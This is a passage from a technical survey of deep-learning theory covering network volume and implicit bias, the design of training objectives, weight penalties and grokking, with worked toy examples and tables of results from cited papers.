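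The matrix rows combine theorems with experiments on five-by-five matrices, using 15 measurements and up to ten layers. Gradient descent did less well with leaky ReLU units, which the theorems don't cover. Extra width did little for random draws in either setting. The results for depth conflict, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that confounding factors may explain the result on images. Alternatively, depth may move the preferred functions closer to the target in one setting and further from it in the other.

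### Deep lifts: counting the ways to hide a small network in a large one

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give the strongest theoretical argument so far for the landscape. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights all lie between −M and M, and choose uniformly at random among the weights that fit all n training examples to within a tolerance τ. The error rate is the probability that the output for a new input is off by more than τ. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, matches the true function, then with high probability the error rate is at most of order

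$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. The large network has about W²D weights, so when w and d are small this is a much smaller number than a count of its weights would suggest.

The proof compares two volumes. One contains the networks that fit the training data but have an error rate above some level t. A network with an error rate above t gets all n independent training examples right with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). Averaged over training sets, the networks in this volume therefore fill at most a fraction e^(−tn) of the whole range of weights.

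The other volume consists of copies of the small network inside the large one, which Madhow and Wang call deep lifts. Suppose the small network has one unit per layer and the large one has two. We give the first unit of each layer nearly the same weights as the small network. The second unit gets a bias close to −M and an almost zero weight from the first unit, so its input is always negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The second unit's outgoing weights can then take any value between −M and M without affecting the result.

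In general, each layer has w working units and W − w silent ones. Of the W² weights between two layers, the W(W − w) that leave silent units are free, and only wW have to stay within narrow intervals. Over the whole network, about wWD weights are constrained. If each must stay within at least a fraction 1/q of its range, the copies fill at least a fraction q^(−wWD) of the total volume. Dividing the volume of bad networks by the volume of these copies gives

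$$\Pr[\text{error rate} > t] \;\lesssim\; q^{\,wWD}\, e^{-tn},$$

which becomes small once t exceeds wWD log q / n. The factor d comes from log q. The working weights need some room to vary, since a set in which they are fixed exactly has no volume at all. But a small change in an early layer can grow through each of the d layers of the small network, so the allowed intervals may have to shrink exponentially with d. An earlier proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by allowing only a finite list of values for each weight.

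The main assumption is that there is a small network, with weights in the permitted range, that matches the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input. Nobody has to know what this network is. The basic theorem also requires independent examples with correct labels. Madhow and Wang give a version for m corrupted labels, with a bound of W(wD + m)d/n. If a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at a multiple of Wε as n grows, so for a network 1,000 units wide it guarantees nothing unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

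An example shows how far this is from practice. Suppose W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, with ten inputs, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01. The large network has about 9 million weights, of which roughly 110,000 are constrained, and log q can be as large as 72. The bound then falls below 100% only after about 8 million examples, almost as many as there are weights. The number of examples needed per weight falls as the network gets wider, because the total number of weights grows as W² and the number of constrained weights only as W.

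This doesn't contradict the theorem that random solutions to wide factorisations are no better than chance. Alexander and colleagues hold the data fixed while the width grows, and in that limit the bound of wdWD/n is useless. Their width theorem also excludes ReLU units, which the silent copies depend on. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that no one trains networks by their rule, which they chose in order to remove the optimiser's influence altogether.

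### Measuring the volume around a trained network

The probability of drawing a trained language model at random is tiny, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate it in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start at the trained weights and move in a straight line until the output probabilities differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. They repeat this in many directions to measure how far the region of similar behaviour extends, then use those distances to calculate the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution would land in it.

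The calculation raises each distance to a power equal to the number of weights, N. With 31 million weights, a direction that reaches 1% further than another counts for about 10^134,000 times as much, so the result depends almost entirely on the few longest directions, which a random sample almost always misses. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour directions that are likely to be flat when they sample, using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. This raised their estimates enormously, which is an improvement because the method rarely overestimates by much. They don't know how far even the improved estimates fall below the true value.

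For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly twelve factors of ten per weight. The volume hypothesis concerns the relative volumes of solutions that fit equally well, so this tiny probability doesn't refute it. The volume also shrank steadily over training, as expected if a network that has learned more has to satisfy more conditions.

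Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights, bears more directly on the dispute. They poisoned one by adding a training term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume around it. Its volume had been the larger of the two for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also fell clearly behind.

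This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the method measures one region at a time, and the total volume of bad solutions also depends on how many regions they occupy. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to volume and fit. They prefer a version in which volume determines which region training reaches and the optimiser affects where in that region it ends. Their method estimates the size of a region, whereas the local learning coefficient describes how fast that size shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

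### Which levers should matter most

For a network trained from scratch, the evidence suggests that the activation function, normalisation and residual connections matter most, because they determine what random weights compute. If they bias the network towards functions that don't suit the task, it can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to generalise, as the ReLU networks did on remainders. The scale of the starting weights comes next. Changing it raised test accuracy by 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment, but only because SGD could exploit the change. Extra width also helps only if the optimiser can exploit it, since random draws gained almost nothing from it.

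Fine-tuning leaves fewer of these choices open, and it starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. The relevant volume is then that of the solutions reachable from those weights, which none of these experiments sampled. The remaining choices are the optimiser, the fine-tuning data and any added penalty, but guess and check does not measure their relative effects.

The direct tests are also very small. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images in two classes. Fitting 1,000 labels by random draws would take about 10^301 draws if each label had coin-toss odds of being right. Teney and colleagues found that the activation function of GPT-2, a transformer, changes how compressible its output is, but they did not train the model. Scherlis and Belrose studied the largest trained network in this work, Pythia 31M, but had no random networks of equal loss to compare it with.

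## Should the training objective be the thing one actually wants?

Most of the experiments on volume varied the architecture, the starting weights or the optimiser and kept the objective fixed. The objective determines both which solution is best and whether gradient descent can find it, so the quantity of interest, such as prediction error or the harm from a wrong diagnosis, can be a poor objective to train on.

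### Three effects of changing an objective

Changing the objective can change which solution is best. Suppose a model has to predict one number for the three observations 1, 2 and 9. Squared error is lowest at their mean, 4, and absolute error is lowest at their median, 2, so training longer will not make the two answers agree.

Training on a different objective from the one we want can also remove a spurious minimum, a point with lower loss than those around it but higher loss than the best solution. Suppose the data determine both w and w², and the right value of each is 1. The loss (w − 1)² + 4(w² − 1)² is zero only at w = 1, but it has a spurious minimum near w = −0.85, where the loss is about 3.7. Gradient descent from −0.5 with small steps ends there. If we drop the second term, w = 1 is still the best solution and is now the only minimum, so gradient descent from the same start reaches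 it.

Finally, a new objective can change which minimum training reaches while leaving every minimum in place. Doubling the toy loss (ab − 1)² doubles every gradient, so a learning rate of 0.05 acts like 0.1. Gradient descent from (4, 0.1) then ends on the other branch of solutions, as in the earlier runs. Reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward in reinforcement learning, similarly aims to change how training finds the best behaviour but not what that behaviour is.

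### Why squared error can have spurious minima

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, deliberately built an objective with no spurious minima. In their setting, a hidden "teacher" network produces the labels,

$$y = \sum_i a_i^*\,\sigma(b_i^* \cdot x) + \text{noise},$$

where the inputs x follow a standard normal distribution and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. A "student" network of the same shape has to recover the teacher's directions b*ᵢ and output weights a*ᵢ from inputs and labels alone.

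Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that squared error has spurious minima for networks of 6 to 20 ReLU units with perpendicular teacher directions and all output weights equal to 1. They ran gradient descent until it stalled at a loss well above zero, then used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to prove that a true minimum lay within two millionths of that point. Gradient descent got trapped more often as the networks grew.

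Ge and colleagues derived a formula that helps to explain the problem. It uses the Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each degree. For unit vectors u and v, the average of hⱼ(u·x)hₖ(v·x) over normal inputs is (u·v)ᵏ if j = k, and zero otherwise. We can write the activation as a sum of these polynomials with coefficients cₖ and multiply out the squared error. Products of different degrees average to zero, which leaves

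$$L = \sum_k c_k^2 \,\Big\| \sum_i a_i^* (b_i^*)^{\otimes k} - \sum_i a_i\, b_i^{\otimes k} \Big\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

b^{⊗k} is the table of all products of k entries of b, so it is b itself for k = 1 and a matrix of pairwise products for k = 2. The weighted sums of these tables are called moments, and reaching the lowest loss means matching the teacher's moments at every degree at once. For ReLU, the factor cₖ² is 0.25 at degree one, 0.080 at degree two, zero at degree three and 0.0066 at degree four.

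Different degrees can pull the student's weights in different directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a spurious minimum as a possible compromise between them, like the point near −0.85 in the one-weight example. The formula shows how such a compromise could arise but does not prove that spurious minima exist, so Safran and Shamir's computer-assisted proof is still needed.

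### Building an objective from low-order moments

Matching the degree-two moment alone isn't enough to identify the teacher's directions. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with output weights of 1, the degree-two moment is the identity matrix, and any two perpendicular unit vectors give the same matrix. In this case, we can identify the directions from the degree-four moment.

Ge and colleagues therefore first replaced the student's activation with c₂h₂ + c₄h₄, which gives a loss that keeps only degrees two and four. Training with this loss recovered the teacher in simulations, but they could only conjecture that it has no spurious minima. Zhao says the guarantee applies to this loss, but the original theorem is about a more complicated objective, G.

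To build G, they used the fact that, for a unit vector b,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,h_4(b\cdot x)\,] = c_4 \sum_i a_i^* (b_i^*\cdot b)^4.$$

We can estimate the left side from data. The right side measures how closely b lines up with the teacher's directions, even though we don't know what they are. Similar averages supply the other degree-four terms. Apart from constant factors,

$$G = \sum_i a_i^* \sum_{j\neq k} (b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2 (b_i^*\cdot b_k)^2 \;-\; \mu \sum_i a_i^* \sum_j (b_i^*\cdot b_j)^4 \;+\; \lambda \sum_j (\|b_j\|^2-1)^2.$$

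The first sum measures crowding, the extent to which several student units overlap the same teacher direction. The second measures alignment, which is high when each unit points along a single teacher direction. The last keeps every unit's length close to 1. With two teacher directions and output weights of 1, the values are:

| Position of the two student units | Crowding | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
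| One along each teacher direction | 0 | 2 |
| Both along the same teacher direction | 2 | 2 |
| Perpendicular, each halfway between teacher directions | 1 | 1 |

The alignment term alone can't separate the first row from the second, but the crowding term can, and for units of fixed length it has no spurious minima if the teacher's output weights are equal. When the largest output weight was more than twice the smallest, Ge and colleagues did find spurious minima, often at points where a student unit mixed several teacher directions. Adding a small amount of the alignment term removes them. The length term shifts the best solution slightly, making the units a little longer than 1. With output weights of 1 and the limiting constants that the theorem suggests, the excess is about two parts in a million.

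The proof is easiest to follow when the teacher's directions are perpendicular. Take a local minimum of G and hold every student unit fixed except one, x. If we use the teacher's directions as coordinates, the part of G that depends on x is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 - \mu\sum_i a_i^* x_i^4 + \lambda(\|x\|^2-1)^2,$$

where αᵢ measures how much the other units already overlap direction i. For a given length of x, this is a concave function of the squares xᵢ², meaning that it curves downward everywhere. Its minima therefore lie at the corners of the allowed region, where a single coordinate accounts for the whole length. So each unit points along one teacher direction.

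If two units point along the same direction, some other direction has no unit, because there are as many units as directions. Crowding there is close to zero, so one of the two units could lower G by turning towards it, which means the point is not a local minimum. Every local minimum therefore has one student unit on each teacher direction, up to order and sign. All these arrangements have the same value of G, so all are global minima.

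Ge and colleagues also proved that at every saddle, G curves clearly downward in some direction. SGD with fresh samples can therefore escape the saddles and approach a global minimum in polynomially many steps. Linear regression then recovers the output weights. The minima of G give the weights that minimise prediction error, even though G does not measure that error.

### How far the theorem carries

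None of the theorem's assumptions hold for real images and text. The inputs must be normally distributed, and the labels must come from a teacher network with one hidden layer. The teacher can't have more units than there are input dimensions, its directions must be linearly independent, and its output weights must be positive and not too unequal.

Some restriction on the teacher is unavoidable. Zhao describes a family of networks with m hidden units whose positive and negative output weights cancel in the low-order moments. To learn them, a method that uses only approximate averages of the label times some function of the input needs either a number of averages or a precision that grows roughly as d^(log m), where d is the input dimension. G consists of exactly such averages. However, the units in these networks also use only about log₂ m input dimensions, so their directions are not independent.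 The result therefore doesn't show that mixed signs alone make a teacher hard to learn.

The designed objective also needs large batches. In simulations with 50 input dimensions and a 50-unit teacher, none of five SGD runs on squared error reached the global minimum. Training on G recovered the teacher, but used batches of 262,144 examples to keep the gradient estimates steady. The simpler loss with degrees two and four needed batches of only 8,192.

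An easier remedy is to give the student more units than the teacher. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, one extra unit made spurious minima much rarer, and with two or more extra they found none, in networks of up to 20 units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this by showing that two extra units turn the symmetric spurious minima it analyses into saddles. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), however, a constrained form of gradient descent trained 19 units on a 17-unit teacher with mixed results. The best minima recovered all 17 directions, but others had two units on one direction and a higher loss.

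Designers can also combine extra width with a changed objective. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) proves that a student network slightly wider than its teacher, trained with a regularised loss, recovers the teacher in polynomial time. Each student unit either aligns with a teacher unit or shrinks to zero. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) instead smooths the loss, for targets that depend on a single hidden direction. Smoothing strengthens the useful part of the gradient near the starting point, so training avoids poor minima. Large modern networks already have extra width, so choosing among many good solutions is probably a bigger problem for them than escaping poor minima.

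### Training on the user's own costs

An objective can be too close to the user's goal even when spurious minima are not a concern. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the training loss can reflect that by weighting pneumonia 99 times as heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares this approach with training on the ordinary loss and applying the 99-to-1 weighting afterwards.

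They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. For each method, they trained the image classifier DenseNet-121 five times for 40 passes through the training data. The weighted loss multiplies the cross-entropy for each image by w_y, the weight of its class y. For the other method, they trained with equal weights and then converted each probability q_y to

$$p_y = \frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_{y'} w_{y'} q_{y'}}.$$

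With only two classes, a 5% probability of pneumonia becomes 84%, and the adjusted classifier reports pneumonia whenever the original probability is above 1%.

They scored both methods on the weighted loss and on the user's utility, which counts correct classifications with the same weights. They repeated the comparison for other diseases and, with a different kind of network, for everyday photographs. The table shows averages over five runs.

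| Class weighted 99 to 1 | Loss: weighted training | Loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
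| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training without the weights and then adjusting the predictions gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every case, by 7% for pneumonia. Even the worst of the five adjusted pneumonia runs had a lower weighted loss than the best weighted run. Without the adjustment, unweighted training did worse than weighted training.

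If the networks learned perfectly, the two methods would give the same outputs, because the adjustment formula also gives the best possible output under the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to what the networks learn. They say a classifier has to learn how likely each class is and then choose an output that reflects how much each kind of error matters. Weighting the loss gives the right choice but can weaken the training signal for learning those probabilities.

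For example, suppose a network in a two-class problem gives every image a 50% chance of pneumonia, but could learn to separate the images into two equal groups with chances of 20% and 80%. Learning this would lower the ordinary loss by 0.193. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled so that a 50% guess gives the same loss as before, it would lower the loss by only 0.008. The reduction is small because the outputs that minimize the weighted loss are close together, at 96% and 99.7% for the two groups.

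But it hardly matters to the user either, because the user would treat both groups as pneumonia. Near the 1% threshold, where the decision changes, the two losses are about equally sensitive. Separating groups at 0.5% and 2% lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0024 and the weighted loss by 0.0023. So the explanation works only if features learned from distinctions the user doesn't need also help with the ones the user needs. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only the networks' predictions, not their features.

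Noise is another possible explanation. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training data, or about 190 images, but these carried nearly a quarter of the total weight under the weighted loss, so a network may fit their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it implies that unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment. That argument doesn't rule out a mixture of noisier learning and correctly weighted outputs.

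The evidence for the gains in utility is also weaker than the evidence for the gains in loss. Two of the six comparisons in the table are ties, and the pneumonia result depends on only about 55 test images with the disease. Autor and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point in each run, which inflates the results for both methods. For pneumonia, though, the gap in loss was present after every pass through the data. An earlier two-class version of the pneumonia study, by three of the same researchers, found only small effects.

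The experiments show that weighting the loss can backfire, but not how often it does. They mainly used one cost ratio, and the theory covers classification with known costs, not interactive tasks or inputs unlike the training data. Within those limits, the unweighted method has a practical advantage. If its probabilities are reliable, users with different costs can share one trained network and each apply their own adjustment.

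## How does a penalty on the weights change what is learned?

An objective can also contain a term that does not depend on the data. The most common is a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which penalizes large weights. This penalty can select one solution from many that fit equally well, but it also makes the fit to the data worse. The selection can take thousands of steps after the network has fitted its training examples.

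### The toy valley with a penalty

Adding the penalty to the toy loss gives

$$L(a,b) = (ab-1)^2 + \lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

Where the gradient is zero, (ab − 1)b + λa = 0 and (ab − 1)a + λb = 0. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, gives λ(a² − b²) = 0, so a = b or a = −b. If a = −b, the equations hold only at the origin. If a = b, they hold at the origin and, when λ is below 1, at the two points a = b = ±√(1 − λ), where ab = 1 − λ. The penalty has therefore shrunk the two curves of solutions to these two points.

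The penalty selects the balanced solutions, but it also changes the fitted function. With λ = 0.1, the output for input 1 is 0.9 instead of 1. Once λ reaches 1, the only minimum is at the origin and the network outputs zero for every input.

At the two remaining points, the curvature is 4(1 − λ) across the old valley and 4λ along its floor. A small penalty tilts the floor only slightly, so the weights move along it slowly. Gradient flow without a penalty keeps a² − b² constant, but with a penalty each small step multiplies it by about 1 − 4ηλ. With a learning rate of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.001, a run that starts at (4, 0.1) fits the training example within a few dozen steps, but a² − b² then takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

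The drift along this valley hardly affects the output, because every point on the floor gives the same function, but in the shape-and-colour network the drift does affect it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01(w₁² + w₂²), a run from (0.6, 0) fits the round red object in about ten steps, near (0.8, 0.2). The difference between the weights then halves about every 350 steps, and the run ends close to (½, ½). The output for a round green object falls from about 0.8 to 0.5 while the training loss barely changes. With the penalty, training reaches this smallest-norm solution from every starting point, rather than only from some, such as zero.

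### Deeper products

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend the analysis to a product of L matrices that has to match a target matrix M:

$$\|M - W_L\cdots W_1\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_i \|W_i\|^2.$$

They prove that, for almost every target, all the minimisers have the same product. The individual matrices can still differ, as (a, b) and (−a, −b) do in the toy network. Each layer also has the same norm at every minimiser. Above a critical value of λ, the best product is zero.

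When the target is a single number, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every minimiser, so all minimisers are equally sharp. When the target is a matrix, Kamber and Parhi give only a lower bound on the sum of the curvatures, and they leave open whether any minimiser reaches it.

The effect of the penalty depends on the number of layers. With two layers and a target of 1, the optimal product of the weights shrinks smoothly to zero as λ grows. With three layers and the loss (abc − 1)² + μ(a² + b² + c²), the optimal product falls only to ½, then jumps to zero when μ passes about 0.397. A penalty can remove unwanted solutions, but it can also create spurious minima. Here it makes the origin a local minimum for every positive μ, because near zero the penalty is quadratic while the gain from fitting the target is cubic. With μ = 0.1, three equal weights that start below about 0.1 shrink to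 zero during training, although a better solution exists.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the whole target is known, so the unpenalised loss already determines the product. The penalty can choose among functions only when data are missing, as in the earlier two-by-two table with entries 1, 2 and 2 and one blank. Kamber and Parhi build on a known equivalence that we can use here. The smallest sum of squared weights that gives a particular product is L times the sum of its singular values (the sizes of its components), each raised to the power 2/L.

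| Number in the blank | Singular values | Their sum (two layers) | Sum of their ⅔ powers (three layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 5 and 0 | 5 | 2.92 |

With a very small penalty, the best two-layer solution therefore puts 1 in the blank, while the best three-layer solution puts 4, which gives the table rank one. Without a penalty, gradient descent on two layers from tiny starting weights also fills in a number close to 4. The function that a penalty on squared weights favours thus depends on the architecture, and it can differ from the one that the optimiser's implicit bias favours.

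### Grokking

In some networks, the weights' slow drift after the network fits its training data turns a solution that fails on new data into one that works perfectly. Power and colleagues first documented this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks.

The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 97-hour clock, 95 + 5 gives 3, and there are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It passed 99% accuracy on the training pairs by step 800 in nine of ten runs, and by step 1,200 in the tenth. On average, it did not pass 99% on the test pairs until step 1,840.

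A network can fit the training pairs by storing each answer separately, which doesn't help with pairs it has not seen, or by learning a rule. Researchers who examined the weights of trained networks found that the networks place the 97 numbers around circles. To add two numbers, the network in effect adds their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so this gives the correct remainder for every pair. The rule needs much smaller weights than memorising does. In the ten runs, the sum of squared weights averaged about 3,700 when the network had memorised the training pairs and around 300 after it had generalised.

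### Late training as norm minimisation

Musat (2025) argues in *The Geometry of Grokking* that, after memorisation, training minimises the norm of the weights among solutions with zero training loss. The paper's simplest example has the same form as the shape-and-colour network. A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights start at (−1, 1) and quickly reach about (0, 2), which fits the training sum but gives 6 for 1 + 3. Over the next few hundred steps, the penalty moves the weights to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly.

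Near the set of zero-loss solutions, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between this gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. The loss therefore keeps the weights near the set but hardly moves them along it. Movement along the set comes mainly from the penalty, which pushes the weights in the direction that reduces their norm fastest while staying on the set.

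The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network with at least as many weights as target values, and gradient flow instead of finite steps. The network must already have memorised the data perfectly, and λ must be vanishingly small. These conditions exclude cross-entropy and ReLU units, as well as AdamW, which Truong and colleagues used.

Musat also tested the idea outside the proof by simulating only the movement of a ReLU network's first layer along the zero-loss set. He recomputed the second layer at every step so that the network always fitted the training data exactly. The task was addition on a 37-hour clock, with 70% of the pairs used for training. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, and the circles appeared. Moving among solutions that fit the training data exactly is therefore enough to produce grokking in this network.

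A smaller norm does not always generalise better. If the correct rule in Musat's example were to double the second number and ignore the first, the run would have reached the right answer at (0, 2) and the penalty would then have moved the weights away from it. Weight decay helps with modular addition because the general rule happens to need smaller weights than memorisation does.

### How long the delay lasts

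Truong and colleagues' paper, a preprint, proposes a formula for the delay. Suppose the gradient of the loss is negligible once the network has memorised its data. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so the norm falls exponentially. The time it takes to fall by a given factor depends on the logarithm of that factor:

$$T_{\text{generalise}} - T_{\text{memorise}} \;\approx\; C\,\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2},$$

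where θ_mem and θ_post are the weights at memorisation and after generalisation, and C is an unspecified constant. If the ratio of squared norms is 10 and ηλ is 0.001, the formula gives 2.3/0.001, or about 2,300 steps, times C.

They tested it in 293 training runs, of which 258 used modular addition, 20 modular multiplication and 15 a task called sparse parity. For weight decay between 0.1 and 1, a straight line in 1/λ fits the time to generalisation with an R² of 0.97. A straight line in 1/η fits it with an R² of 0.92. The table compares the delays the formula predicts when C = 1 with those implied by the averages they report at a learning rate of 0.001.

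| Weight decay λ | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm afterwards | Formula with C = 1 | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 19,400 | About 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 7,900 | About 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 4,800 | About 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 2,300 | About 1,000 |

The last row nearly matches the worked case, but the delay is about 1,000 steps instead of 2,300. Part of the gap arises because multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ shrinks their squares by a fraction of about 2ηλ, which would halve the estimate. The pattern does not hold outside this range of λ, as no run generalised within 15,000 steps at 0.01 and below or at 5.0.

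Some results depart widely from the formula despite the high R² values. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 should make training take about 20 times as long if the norms stay similar, but the time to generalisation rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of about 120. In arithmetic modulo 97, the delay was 3.5 times as long for multiplication as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm ratio for multiplication, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about 1.2 times as large as for addition. The evidence therefore supports the direction of each effect, and a rough 1/λ scaling on one task, better than it supports the full formula.

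The formula forecasts the delay moderately well. Using the norms from a short window after memorisation, it predicted the delay with an average error of 34.6% over 60 runs, and it nearly always overestimated.

Besides a negligible gradient, the proof assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights around the solution, that the learning rate is small relative to λ, and that the network reaches a high-norm memorising solution. The formula also needs both norms as inputs, and the theory doesn't predict them for a new task.

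The sparse parity runs test the case where there is no high-norm solution to leave. The network was given 20 to 40 bits and had to learn whether an odd or even number of three particular bits were 1. In all 15 runs it generalised no later than it fitted the training data, and the squared norm ended 1.6 to 2 times higher than it was at that point. The absence of a delay fits the theory, but these runs used a different architecture and plenty of data, either of which could also explain why the network never memorised first.

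With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 1, AdamW generalised in all five runs, but SGD failed completely. Its weights shrank almost to zero before it had memorised anything. Adam rescales the gradient so that each weight takes a step of roughly η even when its gradient is small, so it can maintain weights of a size up to about 1/λ despite the decay. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, and at λ = 1 they are too small to offset the decay.

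Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, produced grokking without an adaptive optimiser in one extreme setting. Kim used gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.2 and λ = 0.0003, and started the network from weights five times the usual size. The network fitted all its training pairs by about step 400 but did not pass 90% on the test pairs until around step 10,500. Kim ran this with a single random seed.

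### Is the norm the cause?

Kim solves the linear case exactly, which shows why the total norm is an imperfect guide to the delay. Some directions in weight space change the training predictions, and the weights settle quickly along these. Others change only the predictions on new inputs, like the difference w₁ − w₂ in the shape-and-colour network. The rest change no predictions, like movement along the toy valley. In Kim's test model with 60 weights, these groups contain 8, 12 and 40 directions. Weight decay shrinks the last two groups at the same rate, but of these two, only the group of 12 affects generalisation.

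In this model the delay still scales with 1/(ηλ), but the logarithm is now of the ratio between the size of the part that matters and the error we accept. The two formulas can give very different delays. When the shape-and-colour run moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (½, ½), the squared norm falls only from 0.68 to 0.5, which gives a logarithm of 0.31. Reducing the difference between the weights to a tenth of its starting value gives a logarithm of 2.3.

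An experiment on transformers also suggests that something other than the norm is closer to the cause. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind the delay formula, measures how evenly the activity in a network's last hidden layer spreads across directions. This measure, spectral entropy, is 1 when every direction has the same variance and 0 when a single direction has all of it. In all ten runs, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

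They then mixed the network's internal representations during training to stop the entropy from falling, which delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. In a further control, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed its normal course in these experiments, growing during memorisation and then levelling off. Generalisation was still late, with a delay of about 8,300 steps in the 28 of 30 runs that generalised. However, mixing may disrupt more than the entropy, and in another architecture, a multilayer perceptron, the entropy fell without any grokking. The control makes the structure of the representation a more likely immediate cause than the weight norm, though weight decay may still push the network towards that structure.

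Other penalties can produce the same delay. The entropy paper reports that DeMoss and colleagues (2024) induced grokking with a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards low rank. In principle, any small penalty that differs between zero-loss solutions leads to a quick fit followed by a slow drift. Suppose we record red as 2, so that the fits satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and add the penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), which favours sparse weights. The weights then drift to (0, ½), whereas a small penalty on squares would take them to (0.2, 0.4). With this penalty on absolute values, the weights also drift at a constant speed, so the delay grows with the distance rather than its logarithm.

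Grokking, or delayed generalisation, doesn't require a penalty on the weights, though weight decay is its best-understood cause. Kim says his theory explains neither grokking without weight decay nor the suddenness of the jump in test accuracy. In his modular-addition run, the directions that mattered rotated during training, a sign that the network was still learning new features. The entropy paper cites a 2025 result by Mallinar and colleagues, who produced grokking in a kernel method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

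### Why the choice between decay and penalty matters

Adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent, but the two differ under momentum. The penalty's gradient enters the running average of gradients, which accumulates its effect over many steps, while weight decay acts on the weights directly. Kim shows that along directions that don't affect the training loss, the penalty shrinks the weights faster than weight decay by a factor of about 1/(1 − β), where β is the fraction of the running average that carries over to the next step. With β = 0.95, the factor is about 20.

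With Adam, the coefficient λ of a penalty λθ² hardly controls how strongly the penalty shrinks a weight θ that the training loss does not affect. The gradient for this weight is 2λθ, and Adam divides it by the gradient's typical size, which cancels λ. The weight therefore moves towards zero by about the learning rate η per step at first, whether λ is 0.001 or 1. This adds to the uneven shrinking that Loshchilov and Hutter identified.

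The 1/λ scaling in the grokking experiments depends on AdamW applying weight decay separately from the gradient, which keeps the decay's strength proportional to λ. But AdamW balances this decay against a rescaled gradient, so it does not minimise the training loss plus a squared-norm penalty. The uniqueness theorem for matrix products and Musat's theorem both concern that penalised loss, so neither applies directly to networks trained with AdamW.

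The product ηλ also indicates whether a run is long enough for decay to affect which solution training finds. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps shrinks the weights that don't affect the loss by only 3%, far too little to move the model to a different solution. Decay also pulls the weights towards zero, not back towards their pretrained values.

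## Does a flatter solution make a better model?

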